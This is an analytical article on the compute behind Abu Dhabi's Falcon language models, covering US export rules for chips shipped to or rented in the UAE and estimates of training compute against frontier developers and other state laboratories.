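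It is unclear how many chips have arrived under the deal, because the targets for the campus are given in units of electrical power. No public document connects any of this capacity with TII. The only machines TII is known to have used for Falcon are those it rented from AWS and Google.

### Export rules for shipped and rented chips

American law treats a chip shipped to Abu Dhabi very differently from one that a customer there uses over the internet. This difference hardly mattered when TII trained the first Falcon models, because the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 but did not extend the rules to the UAE until 2023. TII therefore did not need to rent computers to get around export controls.

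The current rule took effect on 10 July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), an exporter still needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces.
- G42 and Core42, its cloud-computing subsidiary.
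- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

US licence exemptions for the UAE depend on approval of the recipient, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs stresses in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Some press coverage wrongly implied that the United States had abolished licences for the UAE altogether. In return for the approvals, the UAE reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls.

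How the rule applies to TII is uncertain. The rule does not name the institute, and its exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and organisations that work for the government under contracts or grants. Hacid calls TII "a government entity" in Google's customer story, but this does not settle its status under American law. If TII is not an agency under the rule, it can apply for approval, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide.

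Renting needs no such approval. For nearly twenty years cloud companies have worked on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results. AWS and Google have not disclosed where they kept the H100s that TII used in 2024. If the chips were outside the UAE, TII used restricted chips without anyone having to export them.

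Amazon and Google can now also install chips in the UAE without a licence. TII could presumably rent those chips on the same terms, though the July rule contains nothing about cloud customers.

Congress may narrow the difference. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the BIS control remote use of restricted chips. Its supporters are mainly concerned about Chinese developers. Senator McCormick's office (2025), speaking for the sponsors of the Senate version, argues that the bureau currently has no authority to require a licence for remote access. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says, more cautiously, that existing controls do not clearly cover rented computing power.

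The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and there is no sign that it has become law since. Even if enacted, it would not automatically stop TII from renting, because the BIS would first have to decide which customers and countries to restrict.

### Control

The best argument for owning chips is control. The owner decides who uses the machines, and no cloud company can raise the price or give the capacity to someone else. The owner can also see how the servers are connected, which TII had to work out by measuring at AWS.

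But owning chips in Abu Dhabi does not bring the independence that the *Financial Times*'s source described in 2023. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or obtain a new authorisation by then. Under the terms reported in 2025, American companies would also own four-fifths of the imported chips. A data centre in Abu Dhabi can also be a military target, a risk that renting servers abroad avoids.

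Germany has tried a middle course. The developers of Soofi S, a German and English language model, trained it in Munich on a cloud run by Deutsche Telekom, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). They consider training in Germany under European data-protection rules part of the model's sovereignty. The chips still came from Nvidia, so the arrangement gives control over the site and the data but not over the hardware supply.

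The run used about 253,000 GPU-hours over 50 days on up to 512 GPUs, about 41% of what all 512 could have supplied in that time. In a shared cloud, other customers can use the remaining capacity, which reduces the cost of keeping such a facility at home.

Using two cloud providers gives TII a more limited independence. If AWS runs short of GPUs or raises its prices, TII can turn to Google, although it had to adapt its code when it moved there in 2024. But both companies are American, so a second provider would be little help if the US government restricted remote access from the UAE.

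## What the compute shows about a state laboratory's reach

The compute a laboratory can put into a single model limits what it can build, whether it rents its chips or owns them. In 2023 TII was roughly a year behind the leading developers by this measure. Two years later, its biggest training run was no larger, while the largest known run elsewhere had grown more than twentyfold.

### Falcon-180B and its rivals in 2023

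Almazrouei and colleagues call Falcon-180B's training the largest openly documented run of its time. They also rank the model among the three best in the world, alongside OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. The first claim excludes those two models because OpenAI and Google did not publish the size of their runs. TII took its figures for both from press reports and leaks.

The ranking is based mainly on a comparison with PaLM-2. On a set of language tests, most of which OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020, Falcon-180B averaged 77.1 points and PaLM-2 Large averaged 77.5. Falcon-180B was clearly behind on only two, RACE (reading comprehension) and ANLI (judging whether a statement follows from a passage). PaLM-2 Large reportedly had twice as many parameters and trained on about as much text, so TII may have nearly matched its scores with half the compute. But both models scored above 85%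 on several of the tests, which makes it hard for those tests to show a difference between them.

Falcon compares less favorably with OpenAI's models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description, and in Winogrande it identifies what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, and in HumanEval the model writes short Python programs.

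| Test | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Falcon-180B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85.5 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Winogrande | 81.6 | – | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| MMLU | 70.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 86.5 |
| HumanEval | 48.1 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 67.0 |

Falcon-180B nearly matched GPT-4 on Winogrande. On MMLU, however, it scored less than a point above GPT-3.5 and almost 16 points below GPT-4, and it was worse than both at programming. Compute was not the only reason: only 3% of Falcon's training text was code, and Almazrouei and colleagues suspect that relying so heavily on web pages hurt its MMLU score. They published no comparison with Anthropic's Claude, which they mention as a product already in wide use. The evidence better supports ranking Falcon-180B among the best open-weight models of 2023, at about the level of GPT-3.5, than in the world's top three.

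Even among open-weight models, Falcon-180B's lead was small for the compute it used. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon-180B used about 4.5 times as much and scored 1.7 points higher on both HellaSwag and MMLU. Its lead was larger on the harder part of ARC, a school-level science test, where it scored 63.7% against Llama's 57.4%. Getting these gains also meant running a model more than two and a half times the size.

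Drawing on leaks, Almazrouei and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used four to five times as much training compute as Falcon-180B. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of training, but labels the figure low-precision. That would be 5.6 times Falcon-180B's compute. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a factor of 5.6 amounts to a lag of about thirteen months.

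That was close for an institute that had released its first large model only the year before, but the gap soon widened. By the end of 2023, the American start-up Inflection had announced a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and Google had announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, thirteen times Falcon-180B's total.

### TII's later runs

TII does not appear to have announced a model with as many parameters as Falcon-180B since then. The compute of the main later training runs can be estimated by assuming six operations per parameter per token.

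| Model | Release | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Compute (FLOP) | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 | 3.5 | 3.8 × 10^24 | up to 4,096 A100 |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | 11 | over 5 | over 3.3 × 10^23 | 1,024 A100 for most of the run |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | August 2024 | 7 | 5.8 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 256 H100 on average |
| Falcon 3 7B | December 2024 | 7 | 14 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1,024 or 2,048 H100 |
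| Falcon-H1-34B | May 2025 | 33.6 | about 18 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 4,096 H100 |

Published counts of the GPUs used for Falcon 3 differ by a factor of two, but the compute estimate does not depend on them. TII's 2024 runs used between a sixteenth and a sixth of the compute of Falcon-180B. Falcon-H1-34B was back to within 4% of Falcon-180B's compute, based on the parameter and token counts in *Falcon-H1* (2025), TII's technical report on the series. This estimate is a little rougher than the others because Falcon-H1 combines the Mamba design with the usual attention mechanism, which compares tokens with each other. Training the six Falcon-H1 models took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in total, compared with 4.1 × 10^24 for the first three Falcon models.

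TII used the same amount of compute to train Falcon-180B on 19 tokens per parameter and Falcon-H1-34B on about 536. Training a small model for a long time takes more compute than its size suggests, but the model then needs little compute each time it is used.

The hardware had also improved. At 40% utilisation, 4,096 H100s would finish Falcon-H1-34B in 26 days, whereas Falcon-180B took at least 71.

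TII got more from this compute the second time. According to *Falcon-H1*, the 34-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions matches or beats Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice as much as the Falcon model. TII also reports that the much smaller Falcon-H1-0.5B performs like a typical 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. By the same rule, training it took about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP, an eighth of what TII used to train Falcon-7B.

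TII made these comparisons itself and could choose which tests to report. The trend they show is still credible, because Epoch AI also finds that newer models score higher for a given amount of compute. But that trend helps every developer, including those with a hundred times as much compute.

### The distance to the frontier in 2025 and 2026

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or 127 times the compute of Falcon-H1-34B. At fivefold growth a year, this put TII three years behind, up from thirteen months. In 2023 Almazrouei and colleagues had estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about 18 months in compute and that the gap was not widening, but for TII's own models it widened quickly.

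By about mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". None came from TII. Some came from relatively young companies rather than technology giants. The French start-up Mistral, for example, trained Mistral Large 2 with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, several times TII's scale.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold has since become a poor marker of the frontier. Grok 3 was the first model to exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

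The largest training run with a public estimate is the one for Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have disclosed too little about later models for a firm comparison. Extrapolating at the same growth rate gives around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest runs of mid-2026, nearly 700 times as much as Falcon-H1-34B used.

Data centres are easier to measure because satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle as the largest by power in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was second with 946 megawatts. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated that the site had a capital cost of $35.8 billion and computing power equal to about 1.11 million H100s. That is 271 times the computing power of the cluster behind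 Falcon-H1-34B. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could repeat Falcon-180B's final run in less than two and a half hours.

No developer would use Colossus 2 that way. It serves several companies, which divide its chips among experiments, training and answering users' requests. Large sites also let a developer attempt many more training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site that December could complete over 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. TII trained Falcon-180B once, and Almazrouei and colleagues write that repeating the training to see how much the results varied would have been too expensive.

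### Why TII did not train a larger model

A shortage of chips explains why TII could not keep up with xAI, but not why TII's largest run stayed the same size. TII used 4,096 H100s for the equivalent of about one month to train Falcon-H1-34B. At 40% utilisation, the same chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Matching Grok 3 would have taken them nearly nine years.

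A six-month run would have cost about seven times as much in rent as TII's actual run. At the price per operation estimated for Falcon-180B's final run, GPT-4's compute would have cost roughly $55 million to $110 million and Grok 3's between $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion, though newer chips would have lowered both costs. Abu Dhabi could easily pay for GPT-4's compute and could pay for Grok 3's if it chose to, but TII does not appear to have published its computing budget.

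Commercial developers spend far more than TII. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Such companies expect to earn the money back by selling access to their models. TII gives its models away, so a larger one would bring prestige and perhaps local business but little direct income. The emirate had enough money for a much bigger training run, but the lack of a business that would repay it probably held TII back.

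Staff departures could have done serious damage, because so few people had run the first training and their experience was hard to replace. Almazrouei and colleagues' paper credits three people with pretraining, the main stage of training: Julien Launay, Pannier and Hesslow. The last two also wrote Gigatron. However, Quentin Malartic, who had worked on Falcon's data and evaluation, was the first author of the report on Falcon 2, so some of the knowledge remained. Departures may help to explain the small runs of 2024. They don't explain why TII stopped at its old level in 2025, when it was again training on 4,096 GPUs, of a newer type.

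The record fits a deliberate change of direction better. Falcon-180B typically needed a server with eight 80 GB A100s to answer questions, while Falcon-7B could run on a laptop chip. Almazrouei and colleagues listed this as a limitation in 2023. They noted that outside developers find smaller models easier to build on and recommended training future models on much more text. They wrote this before the later models existed, so it was not an excuse made up afterwards. *Falcon-H1* continues the argument by presenting efficiency as a main aim and phones and other small devices as a use.

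The 2023 advice also covered larger models, recommending 10 to 15 trillion tokens for them. Training a new 180-billion-parameter model on that much text would have taken between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, three to four times Falcon-180B's total. TII followed the advice about text but cut the number of parameters by four-fifths. Most likely, its leaders did not think a larger free model was worth several times the price, and efficiency gave them a good reason to stop competing on size.

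TII's latest releases go further in that direction. In October 2026 it introduced Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the dialect, idioms and culture of the Emirates, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Al-Ittihad in *الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) presented TII's speech-recognition system the same week. Even if TII had trained Falcon-Emirati from scratch on as much text as Falcon 3, it would have needed less than a sixth of Falcon-180B's compute. A model like this meets a local need that the largest American developers have less reason to serve, and the gap in compute with Grok 3 matters much less here.

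### Other state laboratories

TII's choices may not be typical. The nearest comparison is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, which released a group of six models called K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026. The headline of Combs (2026), *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, describes this release. "Fully open" means that the university published the training data, code and logs as well as the finished parameters, which is more than TII released for Falcon.

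*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report, gives enough detail to calculate the training compute. The largest model is a mixture of experts, with 375 billion parameters but only about 23.6 billion used for each token. Based on those active parameters, its main training phase of 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A smaller model, which uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token, was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens and took twice as much compute, about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Later training on selected text added roughly a tenth to each total.

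The most compute-intensive K2 Horizon run, carried out in the same city three years later, used only slightly more compute than Falcon-180B's. All six K2 Horizon models together took about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP in their main training phase, less than half of the estimate for GPT-4. MBZUAI had better equipment than TII had in 2023. It trained on Nvidia H200s with a 400 Gbps network connection for each GPU, eight times the bandwidth TII had on AWS. MBZUAI could therefore use the fully sharded method that had scaled poorly for TII.

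MBZUAI used this compute to train a much more capable model than Falcon-180B. *K2-Horizon* reports that the 375-billion-parameter model beat four recent open-weight rivals and one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of working with software tools. The model came close to another version of GPT-5.6 on that test, but lagged behind the open-weight rivals in expert-level science. By November, two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, topped Epoch AI's index of general capability, so even the favourable results are comparisons with models less capable than the best available.

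The compute total also leaves out part of the effort. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Horizon training text were synthetic, meaning language models wrote them. Almazrouei and colleagues described many synthetic-data methods in 2023 as "closer to distillation than true pretraining", because the new model learns partly from an older one. A laboratory with modest compute can therefore benefit from other developers' much larger training runs, but only if someone has paid for them.

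Other laboratories can then build on the result. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a series of Arabic models built from the finished K2 Horizon models, with average scores on Arabic tests 9 to 35 points higher. For a state that mainly wants good models in its own language, this is far cheaper than training from scratch.

At least one other Gulf state institution has trained a model with more compute than Falcon-180B. Epoch AI's list of models trained with over 10^25 FLOP includes Metabrain, from Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI labels the estimate low-precision, but if it is right, Metabrain used nearly three times as much compute as Falcon-180B. Aramco is an unusual state developer because it is very rich and has its own industrial uses for a model.

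Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else, including governments, universities and Chinese companies, shared the remaining 29%. A state laboratory can rent from most of these five companies, as TII did, but it competes with customers such as Anthropic for the same machines.

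The chip imports proposed for G42 in 2025 could change Abu Dhabi's position. At 40% utilisation, one year's worth of those chips could supply the compute used to train Grok 3 in four to six weeks. But neither TII nor MBZUAI has a known claim on them, and by the time G42 has them running, the largest developers will probably be training models with much more compute than Grok 3 used.
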